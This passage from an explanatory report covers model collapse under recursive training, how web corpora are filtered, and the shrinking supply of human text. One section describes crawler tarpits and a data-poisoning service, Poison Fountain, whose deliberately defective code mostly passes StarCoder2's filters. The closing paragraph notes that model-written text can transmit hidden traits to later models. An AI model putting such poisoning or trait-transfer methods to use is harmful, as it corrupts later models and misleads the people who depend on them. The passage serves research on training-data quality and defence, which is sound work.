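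Output can also be good but lack variety. Nguyen and colleagues asked people for creative hypotheses and short stories, with and without help from a model. As more of a population used the same agent, the average rating for usefulness and creativity rose while diversity generally fell. In one task, people had to explain why the stars might be disappearing one by one. People working alone suggested a passing cloud, aliens draining the stars' energy, and an artist erasing an illusion. The model's three example answers all involved dark matter. Any one of them would satisfy a person who wanted one good idea, but a thousand people asking separately would get much the same idea.

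More diversity remained when the agent's answers came from a mixture of models and personas instead of a single model, and when users could work through ideas with the agent in more detail. Mixing models had not helped in the closed conversations, where three different models read the same growing transcript. The people in this experiment worked separately, so one person's text never became part of another's input.

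## What happens when models are trained on text written by models

Model collapse is a loss of quality or diversity in successive generations of models trained on the output of earlier models. It carries over to every agent later built on an affected model, unlike the narrowing that happens within a conversation.

How much models degrade when trained on model-written text depends mostly on what else is in the training corpus. In nearly every study, models trained only on their predecessor's output get worse. If developers keep the original human text and add model output to it, the average error usually levels off, but rare material can still disappear and errors that successive models share can build up.

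### Fitting a normal distribution again and again

The simplest example involves no language model. A normal distribution, or bell curve, is fully described by its mean and its variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. Each generation works like this:

1. Draw 100 random values from the current curve.
2. Fit a new curve to those values.
3. Discard the values and start again from the new curve.

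The standard fitting method is maximum likelihood, which picks the curve that makes the observed values most probable. Its estimate of the variance is the average squared distance from the sample's own mean. A sample lies slightly closer to its own mean than to the true one, so this estimate is a little too small on average:

expected new variance = (1 − 1/100) × old variance

The expected variance therefore shrinks by 1% a generation. After 100 generations it is 0.99^100, or about 37%, of the original. The median is lower, at about 13%, because a few runs in which the variance stays high raise the average.

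Dividing by 99 instead of 100 makes the variance estimate correct on average but does not prevent the collapse. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues prove in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024) that the variance still goes to zero with probability 1. Each generation now multiplies the variance by a random factor that averages 1, but equal percentage gains and losses do not cancel. A 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the starting variance. The mean also wanders, since nothing pulls it back toward its original value.

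Variance shrinks more slowly when each generation is trained on a larger sample. With a million values per generation, 100 generations would reduce the expected variance by only 0.01%. For common patterns in a corpus of trillions of words, this sampling error is negligible.

### Why rare cases disappear first

Rare patterns are more likely to be lost. Suppose a corpus mentions each of 1,000 obscure facts once on average. Each model learns the frequencies in its corpus exactly, and the next corpus is a random sample of the same size from that model. The first sample has about a 37% chance of missing any given fact, so about 370 facts disappear in the first generation. They cannot come back, because the next model gives them a probability of zero. After ten generations, about 840 are gone. The total number of mentions stays the same on average, so the roughly 160 surviving facts average about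 six mentions each.

If this continues long enough, only one outcome remains. Each outcome's chance of being the one that remains equals its share of the original data. Real language models generalise and rarely give anything a probability of exactly zero, so the example overstates how final the losses are. Seddik, Chen and colleagues studied a similar statistical model of language in *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024). The model always collapsed when trained only on synthetic data, and adding real data helped only if the amount of synthetic data was chosen carefully.

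Shumailov and colleagues call the loss of rare cases early collapse. In late collapse, the model's output has little resemblance to the original data and usually much less variance. They trace both to three kinds of error:

- Statistical error comes from finite samples. It is the only kind in the example of the 1,000 facts.
- Expressivity error occurs when a model cannot represent the data. A single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks will put probability in the gap between them, however large the sample.
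- Approximation error comes from the training procedure, such as the choice of objective.

More data removes the first kind of error but not the other two. Expressivity error on its own occurs only in the first model, because later models can represent whatever the first one produced.

### The original language-model experiment

Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term "model collapse" and tested the idea on OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They first trained it further on a set of Wikipedia articles, which reduced its perplexity on them from 115 to 34. A perplexity of 34 means the model is about as uncertain about the next fragment of text as if it were choosing among 34 equally likely ones.

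The model then read the articles in blocks of 64 fragments and wrote a continuation of equal length for each. These continuations became the training data for the next generation, and so on. The researchers ran the experiment five times in each of two versions:

- With no original data after the first generation, the models still learned part of the task but got worse. The paper gives the loss as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points", which could mean a rise from 20 to 28 or an increase of that size over the first model's 34.
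- With a random 10% of the original data in every generation, there was only minor degradation.

One prompt was about medieval church towers. The first model continued it with an error-filled passage about churches, and the model nine generations later listed jackrabbits with tails of various colours.

Some of this narrowing probably comes from how the models generated text. The team used beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random. That removes unusual wording in every generation, before any training. But repetition is not the whole explanation, since perplexity doubled when the researchers penalised repeated phrases.

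Other parts of the design should have slowed the collapse. Every generation started from a model that had already learned from human text, and the prompts came from the original articles.

The theory is more pessimistic than the experiment. In the general formula, each new corpus can mix the newest model's output, the previous corpus and the original data. The proofs assume that each new corpus contains only the newest model's output, which the *Author Correction* (2025) makes clear by fixing a misprint in the statement of that assumption. They do not cover the process that the paper describes as happening on the internet, in which new data is added to the old.

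### Keeping the old data

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares two ways of handling old data. Under replacement, each model trains only on its predecessor's output. Under accumulation, each model trains on the original data plus the output of all earlier models.

They analysed linear regression, which predicts a number as a weighted sum of d features. The original data has T examples, and each answer includes random noise with variance σ². The first model estimates the weights from these examples, then produces new answers for the same T inputs, with fresh noise added. The next model learns from these new answers.

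Let e₁ be the error that the noise in the first batch causes in the estimated weights, e₂ the error from the noise in the second batch, and so on. Under replacement, each model starts from its predecessor's mistaken weights and adds a new error:

error in the weights after n generations = e₁ + e₂ + e₃ + … + eₙ

Under accumulation, the newest batch is only 1/n of the pool. It is centred on the latest weights, so including it moves them by only eₙ/n:

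error in the weights after n generations = e₁ + e₂/2 + e₃/3 + … + eₙ/n

The errors are independent and average zero, so their expected squares add up. The test error, which is the expected squared error of the predictions after subtracting unavoidable noise, is then:

- under replacement, E₁ × n
- under accumulation, E₁ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²), which never exceeds E₁ × π²/6, or about 1.645 × E₁

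Here E₁ = σ²d / (T − d − 1) is the first model's test error. With d = 100 features, T = 1,101 examples and a noise variance σ² of 1, it is 100/1,000 = 0.1. The table shows the test error of later models. It includes a third method that Gerstgrasser and colleagues considered, in which the training set grows at the same rate as under accumulation but contains only the latest model's output. The last column shows the error if all the data were real.

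| Generation | Replacement | Growing but purely synthetic | Accumulation | Same amount of real data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| 10 | 1.000 | 0.293 | 0.155 | 0.010 |
| 100 | 10.000 | 0.519 | 0.163 | 0.001 |
| Limit | no limit | no limit | 0.164 | 0 |

By generation 100, the original data is only 1% of the accumulated pool, but the error is still below 0.165, so diluting human data does not by itself make errors grow without limit. With the third method, the error grows slowly but indefinitely, so larger training sets alone are not enough to stop errors from growing.

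Experiments with small language models gave similar results. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. The models' predictions on test stories got worse with every generation under replacement, but stayed as good or improved under accumulation. Replacement did more damage when the models generated text with less randomness, which supports the suspicion that beam search contributed to the earlier result. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote TinyStories, so the "real" data was also synthetic and might have contained fewer rare cases to lose than human writing would.

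In a test on images of faces, error rose even with accumulation, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces kept major differences such as gender but seemed to lose glasses and accessories. This loss is the early collapse that Shumailov and colleagues describe, and an average error score can hide it.

### When accumulation does not protect a model

The π²/6 bound relies on errors being random and independent, so they partly cancel. Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, studied repeated maximum-likelihood fitting more generally. According to Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data*, that work shows that accumulating data prevents collapse only under regularity conditions. In statistics, such conditions typically concern how smoothly the predicted probabilities change with the model's parameters. Keeping the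 old data therefore does not guarantee that every kind of model will avoid collapse.

Errors that all point the same way are another problem. Suppose people publish a model's longer answers more often than its shorter ones, so that the published sentences are longer on average than those the model learned to write by an amount b. Each generation trains on the published text and adds another b. Ignoring random noise, the excess in sentence length would be:

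- under replacement, 9b after ten generations and 99b after 100
- under accumulation, b × (1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n), which is 1.9b after ten generations, 4.2b after 100, and has no upper limit
- with 75% fresh human text and 25% output from the latest model in every generation, never more than b/3

Accumulation greatly slows this kind of drift, but only a continuing supply of human text stops it. The smaller that supply, the further the drift can go before it stops. With 10% fresh human text, the excess could reach 9b.

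The sentence-length example is a case of biased selection, and Zhang and Chen report that Qiao and colleagues found such selection can speed up collapse. Zhang and Chen themselves studied variable selection, where a program picks the most relevant variables from a large set and fits a model to those alone. They tested this on data with 4,088 gene measurements but only 71 samples. As models supplied the labels for later generations, the program's selections moved away from the variables it had picked with real labels. Later steps cannot use a variable that the program has discarded. Accumulation can prevent the problem if the relevant variables still rank highest in the pooled data, but a larger sample does not correct a ranking that has already reversed.

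Selecting which generated text to train on can also help, but the outcome depends on what the selection favours. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites methods in which a verifier accepts or rejects each generated passage before it enters the corpus, and reports that these methods maintain diversity.

Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan (2026), in *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models*, worked out how quickly fresh data removes old errors in diffusion models, which generate images and other data by gradually removing noise. If a fraction α of each generation's training data is fresh and real, an error from m generations ago is multiplied by about (1 − α)^(2m). With half the data fresh, an error's contribution falls to a quarter after one generation and to about 0.1% after five. With a tenth fresh, about 35% remains after five generations. The formula applies when each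 generation's error is small, and it holds only up to constant factors. Each generation also adds new errors, so the total does not fall to zero unless training itself becomes more accurate.

### Strong model collapse

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) are much more pessimistic about mixing real and synthetic data. In *Strong Model Collapse*, they find that even a small, constant share of synthetic data can eventually stop a model from improving as its training set grows.

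Their setting is again linear regression, but with a single round of training. A share p of the examples comes from a slightly wrong rule, and c² is the average squared difference between the wrong rule's answers and the right ones. With enough data, the fitted weights end up a fraction p of the way from the right rule to the wrong one, which causes a squared error of p²c². For n examples, the total is roughly

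test error = σ²d/n + p²c²

More data reduces the first term but not the second. With a noise variance of 1, 100 features and c² = 1, a synthetic share of 1% adds 0.0001 to the error. A million examples give a total error of 0.0002, half of it from the synthetic data. Ten million would reduce the error to 0.00001 if all were real, but only to 0.00011 if 1% were synthetic. If 25% of the data is synthetic, the second term is 0.0625, which exceeds the first once there are more than 1,600 examples.

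The paper's abstract uses 1% as its example of a harmful share, and *Context Collapse* cites 0.1%. Neither figure is a threshold, because any constant share produces an error floor in this model. The floor shrinks with the square of the share, so at 1% it is very low and matters only to someone who needs an even lower error.

Giving synthetic examples less weight does not remove the floor unless their weight goes to zero. Poor synthetic data generally harms larger models more, although, according to the theory, this can reverse once a model has more parameters than training examples.

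Dohmatob and colleagues also tested the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model. Moderate amounts of synthetic text slowed its improvement. They expect it to eventually plateau or improve very slowly, but this is a prediction, so the language-model evidence is weaker than the mathematical result.

The theory may define synthetic data too broadly. Its definition includes any training data distributed differently from the test data, so human-written legal contracts would count as synthetic if the test data were human forum posts. Developers routinely mix such sources. A linear model must fit one rule to all its data, but a large language model can learn different patterns for different kinds of text. It could probably learn to treat much AI text as another genre, which would weaken the effect. This would work less well for AI text that closely resembles human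 writing and contains subtle mistakes.

Studies of actual language-model training suggest that the kind of synthetic text matters. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) examined a single generation of training at larger scales and found that most of the benefits came from rephrased text, in which a model rewrites existing documents. Textbook-style text that a model wrote from scratch often made performance worse, even when mixed with a large proportion of natural text, and the harm was greatest with small amounts of training data. *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?* (2024) reports that performance fell as the synthetic share rose, and that the synthetic text overused certain word sequences. It proposes replacing only some of the words in human documents, and proves that in a simplified model this keeps the error below a fixed limit.

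Rewriting and partial editing both keep information from a human document in every example, which may explain why they do less harm than unrestricted generation. Many people who use AI on the web do something similar when they give a model notes to turn into an article.

### Models that learn from each other

These studies all follow one line of models, but the web contains output from many models, and developers can train on text from each other's models. *What happens when generative AI models train recursively on each others' outputs?* (Vu et al., 2025) studies the case where every model learns from all the others. According to *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (Wu, Zhou and Su, 2026), learning from each other can improve the models' performance but also makes them more alike.

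Wu and colleagues represent training as a network, with an arrow from A to B if B trains on A's output. The network can have any pattern of connections, which makes their paper the closest theoretical match to a web full of agents. A source is stable if it does not learn from anything else in the network. Human data is stable, and so is a model that nobody retrains, because its errors do not grow.

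Whether a learning model collapses then depends on two conditions:

1. A model collapses if no chain of arrows leads to it from any stable source. It may belong to a closed group whose members train only on each other.
2. A model also collapses if a chain of arrows leads to it from a model that meets the first condition, even if it has human data as well.

Every other learning model avoids collapse. A model can therefore train entirely on synthetic text without collapsing if the text comes from models that are connected to stable sources and not to an unstable group.

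The second condition is more surprising because it applies even to a model that keeps training on human data. Suppose models C, D and E train only on each other, while B trains on E's output and a constant share of human data. B also collapses, however large that share is, but a larger share makes the collapse much slower. If a tenth of B's data comes from E, B inherits only a hundredth of E's squared error. When E's squared error grows by 0.1 a generation, B's grows by 0.001, so B takes 100 generations to degrade as much as E does in one. The theorem describes what happens after unlimited rounds of training, so a collapse this slow might never matter.

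Adding one training link between models can also change the result for a whole network. In one simulation, a finished model A supplied data to other models, one of which also used human data. Over 50 rounds, every learning model's error stayed below five times what it would have been with real data alone. When A was then trained on the output of model B, whose only source was A, the two formed a closed loop and the errors of all five models began to grow. The largest passed 80 times the error expected with real data alone. Small image generators trained in the same two networks showed a similar contrast.

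A fully closed loop looks unlikely at present for general-purpose language models, because a corpus built from Common Crawl is still mostly pages without AI text. Closed loops seem more plausible in specialised training, for example when a group of models produces practice problems and solutions only for each other.

The theory also makes assumptions that fit the web less well. It assumes that all the models have the same learning target and that their random errors average zero, but agents on a forum follow their owners' instructions, and successive models may share habits of style. It also assumes that models learn only from the latest round of data, while real developers can keep older text.

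### How the definition decides the verdict

Much of the disagreement about model collapse arises because researchers use the term for several different outcomes. Gerstgrasser and colleagues list four: error that grows without limit, output that concentrates on one or a few types, output that becomes uniform, and the amplification of earlier models' quirks. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) discuss the term's different meanings at length in *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think*, which Wu and colleagues cite when choosing their own definition.

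The accumulation example shows how much the definition matters. Its error rises from 0.100 to 0.155 after ten generations and never exceeds 0.165. Whether that counts as collapse depends on the test:

| What counts as collapse | What happens in the example | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Error grows without limit (Gerstgrasser and colleagues) | It stays below 0.165 | No collapse |
| Error grows without limit relative to the same amount of real data (Wu and colleagues) | It is 15.5 times as high after 10 generations and 163 times after 100 | Collapse |
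| More data stops reducing the error (Dohmatob and colleagues) | It levels off at 0.164 instead of falling to zero | Collapse |
| Rare cases disappear (Shumailov and colleagues' early collapse) | The example contains no rare cases | Cannot tell |

The second row uses Wu and colleagues' definition but not their theorems, which do not cover training sets that grow this quickly. *SIGMA* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2026) instead measures whether the embeddings of a model's output occupy a shrinking range. A model could narrow by that measure while its average predictions remained good.

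All of these definitions are valid, but they suit different questions. The first is the most relevant to whether future models will become useless. The second and third matter more to a developer deciding whether to pay for human text, because they measure how much better a model would be with real data. The fourth matters most to people who rely on models for knowledge of minority languages or rare diseases.

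Headlines about model collapse often leave out its definition and the conditions under which it occurs. In *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) describe collapse as inevitable when models train exclusively on synthetic data. This is well supported for repeated training on the newest output. They also say collapse is generally considered irreversible and recovery nearly impossible, but that is true only of a line of models with no access to earlier data. A developer who still has the old corpus can train a new model on it.

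### How well the assumptions fit real training

Accumulating data is closer to what happens in practice than replacing it. Archives keep old pages, and developers have been enlarging their corpora. Gerstgrasser and colleagues note that the training text for Meta's Llama models grew from 1.4 trillion tokens to 2 trillion and then to 15 trillion. People also keep writing new text, which neither of the two basic schemes includes. The results of Khelifa and colleagues, and those of Wu and colleagues for models with a steady supply of human data, fit this situation better and suggest that errors can stay limited as long as human text remains a substantial part of each new corpus.

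Several of the alarming theorems describe what happens as the number of generations goes to infinity, but the major model families have gone through only a handful since AI text became common online. When a normal distribution is repeatedly fitted to samples from the previous fit, collapse takes about as many generations as there are samples in each one. Random sampling is therefore unlikely to gradually erase common patterns from very large corpora. But a fact that appears only a few times could still vanish within a few generations if nobody writes about it again.

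Shared and systematic errors are a more serious concern. The AI text on the web comes from different models, and people choose what to ask for and what to publish. Those choices can correct mistakes or add new information. But developers also train models to produce answers that people like, and different models may pick up similar habits of style. Shared errors do not average out, and adding more AI text that contains them reinforces them. The theory of accumulation covers this case least, although it may be the most realistic one.

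The experiments are also small. Those that repeatedly trained language models used models with up to about 125 million parameters, and mostly trained them on children's stories or a modest set of Wikipedia articles. The larger study of synthetic text covered only one generation. The experiments mainly measured how well models predict typical text. A better test of what happens on the web would train several generations on a mixture of old human text, new human text and published AI text from different models, and check separately whether the models can still reproduce rare facts.

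## What enters future training corpora, and how their builders respond

Corpus builders discard most of what crawlers collect. The published filters select pages by language, length, layout and apparent quality, none of which shows whether a person or an AI wrote the text. Fluent AI text tends to pass these filters, and some filtering steps probably raise its share of the corpus.

### From a published page to a training example

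*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that most developers use a crawl of the open web that at least partly overlaps with Common Crawl. Common Crawl already misses some agents' writing. He and Govindan (2026) note in *DeGenTWeb* that it captures little text from pages that load their content in the browser. A forum that loads posts this way could have millions of posts by agents, with almost none of them in the archive.

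Software then extracts the main text and drops menus and advertisements. It normally keeps an article whether a person or an AI wrote it. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a custom extractor for 245 billion raw pages, written because open-source extractors often damage or drop mathematics and code.

Simple rules about a page's form remove the most documents. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an openly documented language model, shows that these rules and an English filter left 38.7 billion of 252.6 billion documents, or about 15%. One rule rejects documents with fewer than five sentences. It would reject a page containing only a one-line token command from Moltbook, but not an agent's essay.

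Two of these checks probably favour AI text, because Visokay and colleagues found that it is more common on English pages and on longer pages. Keeping only English pages raises the share of AI text by about nine percentage points.

After applying the quality rules of Dolma, a public training corpus, to English pages, He and Govindan classified the 117,069 sites that still had at least 15 pages. Of the remaining sites first archived in early 2026, 20.9% consisted mostly of AI text. The true share is probably higher, because their detector misses text from many recent models.

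Deduplication removes pages that share most of their wording with another page. It works well against templates and copied posts, but it doesn't remove the same answer written in different words by a thousand agents, such as the dark-matter explanations for the vanishing stars.

Many builders next score the remaining pages with a quality classifier, a small model trained to tell good examples from ordinary web text. According to *Gaperon* (2025), the good examples for DCLM, a widely used web corpus, included popular posts on Reddit's r/ExplainLikeImFive and instructions that language models had generated. A classifier trained on such examples could well give higher scores to text that sounds as if a model wrote it. The size of this effect is hard to predict, because *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that these classifiers help mainly by removing the worst pages, and the pages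 they keep do not closely resemble the good examples.

Quality filters can also reduce the variety of human text. *Reflections and New Directions* cites research in which filters trained on Wikipedia and similar sources favoured text from wealthy, educated, urban areas.

Finally, builders decide how often each source appears. Favouring well-linked sites lowers the share of AI text but doesn't eliminate it. A corpus with half its pages from Visokay and colleagues' most central tier and half from the least central would be about 20% AI text, and one drawn entirely from the most central tier would still be nearly 12%.

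### Machine-made junk in Common Crawl and FineWeb

Some website operators deliberately feed worthless pages to AI crawlers, and these pages are a useful test of the filters. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies crawler tarpits, which answer a crawler with an endless maze of generated pages, and data-poisoning services, which send it plausible text and code with deliberate errors.

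The researchers searched Common Crawl's six monthly crawls from January to June 2026 for pages from eight web addresses that people had disclosed on Reddit. Three of the addresses accounted for 704 captures, which included 564 distinct documents. Most of these came from Nepenthes, a tarpit that builds sentences with a Markov chain, which chooses each word according to what followed the previous words in a sample text. Nepenthes is much simpler than a language model and is not an agent.

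Zhang and colleagues then ran the archived pages through a reproduction of the pipeline behind FineWeb, a large public corpus built from Common Crawl. About 3.0% of the Nepenthes junk pages survived, compared with 8.7% of ordinary crawled pages. The filters separated the two better than these figures suggest, because FineWeb requires English and only 28.1% of the ordinary pages were in English. About 31% of those English pages must therefore have survived, about ten times the rate for the junk.

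Reproductions of two other pipelines, for the corpora C4 and DCLM, let through 6.1% and 5.9% of the nonsense pages from Nepenthes. The DCLM pipeline kept a much smaller share of ordinary pages, 0.2%, but that was only about four pages in the sample.

At least one junk page is also in the released version of FineWeb. The team checked two crawls that had captured 36 Nepenthes pages and found one of those pages in the corpus, about the number expected at a 3% survival rate. The page includes a garbled sentence about "the Red Sox against the Dutch".

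The filters were much worse at catching errors of content. Annotators checked code from Poison Fountain, a data-poisoning service, and found broken logic, misused functions or other defects in 66.5% of the samples. The public filtering pipeline for StarCoder2, a code model, accepted 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub. Of the checked samples that passed, 65.2% were defective, almost the same share as before filtering.

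The 564 documents are a negligible part of an archive with billions of pages. All three addresses belonged to the tools' developers, and the code test assumes that someone would upload the code to public repositories. The team also did not train a model on any of this material. But agents write far more coherently than a Markov chain, so we expect their pages to pass the text filters at a much higher rate than 3%.

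### Synthetic data that developers make on purpose

Developers also generate training text deliberately. They can choose the source document, the instructions, the model that writes the text and the text's share of the training data, and they can discard the text if it doesn't help. They can't do any of this with AI text that a crawler collected without their noticing.

*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) tests when deliberately generating training data helps. The researchers had a small language model rewrite web pages that a classifier had rated highly for educational value. They then trained new models, most with 1.2 billion parameters, on 21 billion tokens each and averaged their scores on 12 tests.

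| Pages rewritten as | Rewritten text only | Half rewritten, half original |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 |
| Tables with a question | 13.74 | 14.83 |
| Lists of questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 |

For comparison, the original pages alone scored 11.82, and DCLM, the best ordinary web corpus in the study, scored 13.77. Mixing in original text improved results for every format, mainly on tests of everyday language and common sense, where the rewritten text was weak. Every mixture tested, from 10% to 90% rewritten text, beat DCLM, and those with 60% to 80% did best.

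The form of the rewriting mattered a great deal. Paraphrases in the style of Wikipedia, mixed half and half with original text, scored 13.14, better than the original pages but worse than DCLM. Using a larger model for the rewriting mostly did not help.

Models trained on varied text from SmolLM2 did better than models trained on tidier but more repetitive text from Qwen 3, a model of similar size. Among 10,000 maths problems written by Qwen 3, 7,619 began with the same heading, whereas SmolLM2 produced 1,897 different openings. Niklaus and colleagues call Qwen 3's repetition "template collapse". In a smaller sample, all of Qwen 3's outputs had complete solutions, compared with only 68% of SmolLM2's. The results suggest that narrow output can harm a later model even when each document looks fine.

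Rewriting can also make poor pages usable. Replacing half of the good pages with rewritten low-quality ones raised the score from 11.82 to 12.99.

Niklaus and colleagues acknowledge that some of these gains may come from training text that resembles the tests. Several tests consist of short questions about a passage or a table, and much of the rewritten text also contains such questions. The study also covers only one generation of models, with at most 6.2 billion parameters. Within those limits, it is good evidence that synthetic text helps when it keeps the content of an existing document, varies in form and is combined with plenty of ordinary web text.

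If 24% of ordinary text is AI text, a corpus that is half ordinary text and half deliberate rewriting contains 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.24 = 62% text that a model wrote or edited. Rewriting is becoming a routine stage of corpus building. *ReScraper* (2026) lists it alongside filtering among current methods for improving web text, and Niklaus and colleagues cite a project that rewrote two trillion tokens.

### The supply of new human text

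People now ask far fewer questions in public. On the programming site Stack Overflow, they posted 1,442 questions in July 2026, compared with 207,204 in March 2014, according to PPC Land (2026). The yearly totals show two separate declines:

- from 2.18 million in 2016 to 1.34 million in 2022, a fall of 39% that happened almost entirely before ChatGPT's release
- from 1.34 million in 2022 to about 109,000 in 2025, a fall of 92%

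Chatbots are the obvious explanation for the second decline, but the first may have more to do with the site's reputation for hostile moderation. The counts exclude deleted questions, so they probably understate the total decline.

Many programmers presumably now put their questions to a chatbot. Those conversations also contain human writing, but only the company that runs the chatbot can readily train on them. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* lists information from users as a source of training data. The decline hurts public archives more than it hurts the largest developers. But even those developers lose the answers that programmers often gave each other on Stack Overflow, which others could correct and vote on.

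One site is weak evidence about the whole web, and people may be writing as much as ever elsewhere. But what they write is getting harder to access. A site can list unwanted crawlers in a file called robots.txt, which crawlers can ignore, or pay a network company to block them. In *Content Independence Day, one year on*, Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear describe how Cloudflare, one such company, now blocks training crawlers by default on new domains.

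Demand for training data has grown at the same time. Weiss and colleagues report that 52% of requests from crawlers with a known purpose served AI training in June 2026, up from 22% in spring 2025. Another 36% came from mixed-use crawlers, which combine training with search or agents, so a site that blocks one may also disappear from search results. The 52% does not measure how much new text developers obtained, since a crawler can fetch the same page many times.

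Publishers and AI companies have signed more than 50 licensing agreements since 2023, according to the same account. Cloudflare benefits from paid access, but it still says in its report that licensing is unlikely to replace all the income publishers are losing. PPC Land reports that Reddit earned $36 million from data licensing in one quarter, compared with $549 million from advertising.

Blocking crawlers probably removes more human text than AI text. Zhang and colleagues cite an audit in which over 28% of the most actively maintained sources in C4 became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024. He and Govindan found that sites made mostly of AI text tend to earn money from one-off visits. Those sites may have less reason to block crawlers.

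Some developers also apply these restrictions to old pages. For its open model, *Apertus* (2025) removed every site that blocks at least one of a list of AI crawlers, including copies archived as far back as 2013. This respects the owners' current wishes but discards text from before AI writing was common. English lost more text than other languages did.

### What six remedies cost and miss

| Remedy | Main cost | What it misses |
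| --- | --- | --- |
| Using only archives from before 2022 | The model learns nothing about later events | All newer human text |
| Provenance records | Platforms and publishers have to keep them | Older pages, and AI text that people post as their own |
| Filtering with detectors | Computing or fees, and some lost human text | Text from new models, if the detector is a cheap one |
| Licensing | Payments and negotiation | AI text that the licensed publisher uses |
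| Verifying content | Expert time, or software that runs and tests code | Accurate text that is repetitive or narrow |
| Down-weighting suspect text | Less influence for human text flagged by mistake | The AI text that stays in |

Old archives are the simplest way to be confident that people wrote a text, so researchers who build detectors rely on them. *DetectRL-X* (2026) took all its human examples from before 2022, and He and Govindan used pages from 2014. The date when an archive captured a page is more reliable than the date printed on it, which a publisher can change. In a training corpus, old archives work best as a permanent part of the mixture. Keeping them while adding newer text limits the growth of random errors, and the model needs the newer text to stay current.

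Ideally, provenance records would show who or what produced a text. Where they are missing, builders can at least keep the address of every page. *Going over Fine Web with a Fine-Tooth Comb* (Altemir Marinas, Kucherenko and Kucharavy, 2025) describes an index of a 1.5-terabyte corpus that includes web addresses and can be searched in under two seconds. If a site later turns out to be machine-made, a builder with such an index can find its pages and remove them before training the next model. Public tips also help, as when Zhang and colleagues found all three sources of junk through Reddit.

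Classifying 100,000 sites with Binoculars, the open detector, cost He and Govindan about $300, using 15 pages from each site. They estimate that Pangram Labs' commercial detector would cost over $100,000 for the same job. But the cheaper option is becoming less useful. After the website builder Wix overhauled its AI tool in September 2026, He and Govindan's system recognised none of the 67 new sites they made with it, while the commercial detector identified them all.

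A large developer might accept paying about $1 to check each site, since ten million sites would cost $10 million. But one verdict per site is useless for a platform where both people and agents write. Checking each page at about 7 cents would cost well over $2 billion for the 38.7 billion documents that Olmo 3 had left after its first filters. These figures are rough, because a large developer could negotiate a lower price or train its own detector.

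Filtering also leaves some AI text behind. Suppose 24% of a corpus is AI text, and a detector catches 72% of it while wrongly flagging 4.5% of human pages. Removing everything flagged lowers the AI share to 8.5%. If the detector catches only 36%, the share falls to about 17%. A sensible compromise would be to use the more accurate detector on the sources that carry the most weight in training.

Down-weighting keeps doubtful text but uses it less often, so each mistake does less harm. *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) tested this on two small models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2, over ten generations of training on partly synthetic data. A detector's confidence determined how likely each text was to enter the next training set. The claim that this prevents collapse may not hold for larger models, and the method still depends on a detector that recognises the newest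 models' writing.

A licence lets a builder use a text but gives little evidence of whether a person or an AI wrote it. Even newspapers publish some AI text. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) collects 8 terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text, which avoids the cost of individual licensing deals, but some of that text comes from the web, so its authorship is also uncertain.

Verification is the only remedy that addresses errors directly, whoever made them, but it is hard to automate. Zhang and colleagues had three people look for defects in 322 Poison Fountain documents. The annotators agreed almost perfectly, scoring 0.92 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. Six language models given the same instructions scored only 0.16 to 0.57 for agreement with the human verdicts. Running code catches some errors that reading misses, but most web text can't be tested this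 way.

### What developers disclose about filtering

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the template for this summary covers scraped pages, private datasets, user data and synthetic data, with less detail required where trade secrets are involved. The template also covers respect for copyright and the removal of illegal content, according to CADE's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before the rules took effect.

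Compliance is patchy. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a public tracker, found 80 summaries and listed 46 models that appeared to need one but had none. Small, open projects such as Pleias and Apertus received the highest grades, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta received grades between C+ and D+.

The summaries from large developers are very general. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra trained on more than 10 trillion tokens of text from public data, partnerships, synthetic data and human-generated text. This confirms that OpenAI used synthetic data deliberately, but it does not show how much of the public data was AI-generated. Anthropic says that its crawler obeys robots.txt and stays out of password-protected pages. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* notes that the company's privacy documentation does not identify the specific data sources for Claude 4.

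A California law that took effect in January 2026 also requires disclosure. The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes OpenAI's response as a short summary that touches on each of the 12 required categories.

Technical reports on smaller models are often more informative. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes using language models to select "high-quality" documents for a corpus that includes Common Crawl data up to October 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. No large developer appears to have published an estimate of how much AI text its web data contains, or how much of that text its filters remove.

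## How agents' writing can shape the behaviour of later models

Even varied, well-written text from agents can change how later models behave. A model trained on descriptions of how AI systems act may come to act the same way. Text may also contain faint statistical patterns from the model that wrote it, and these can pass on a trait that the text never mentions. Researchers have deliberately produced both effects in experiments, but nobody has shown that posts from an agent forum changed the behaviour of a released model.

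### Pretraining on accounts of good and bad AI

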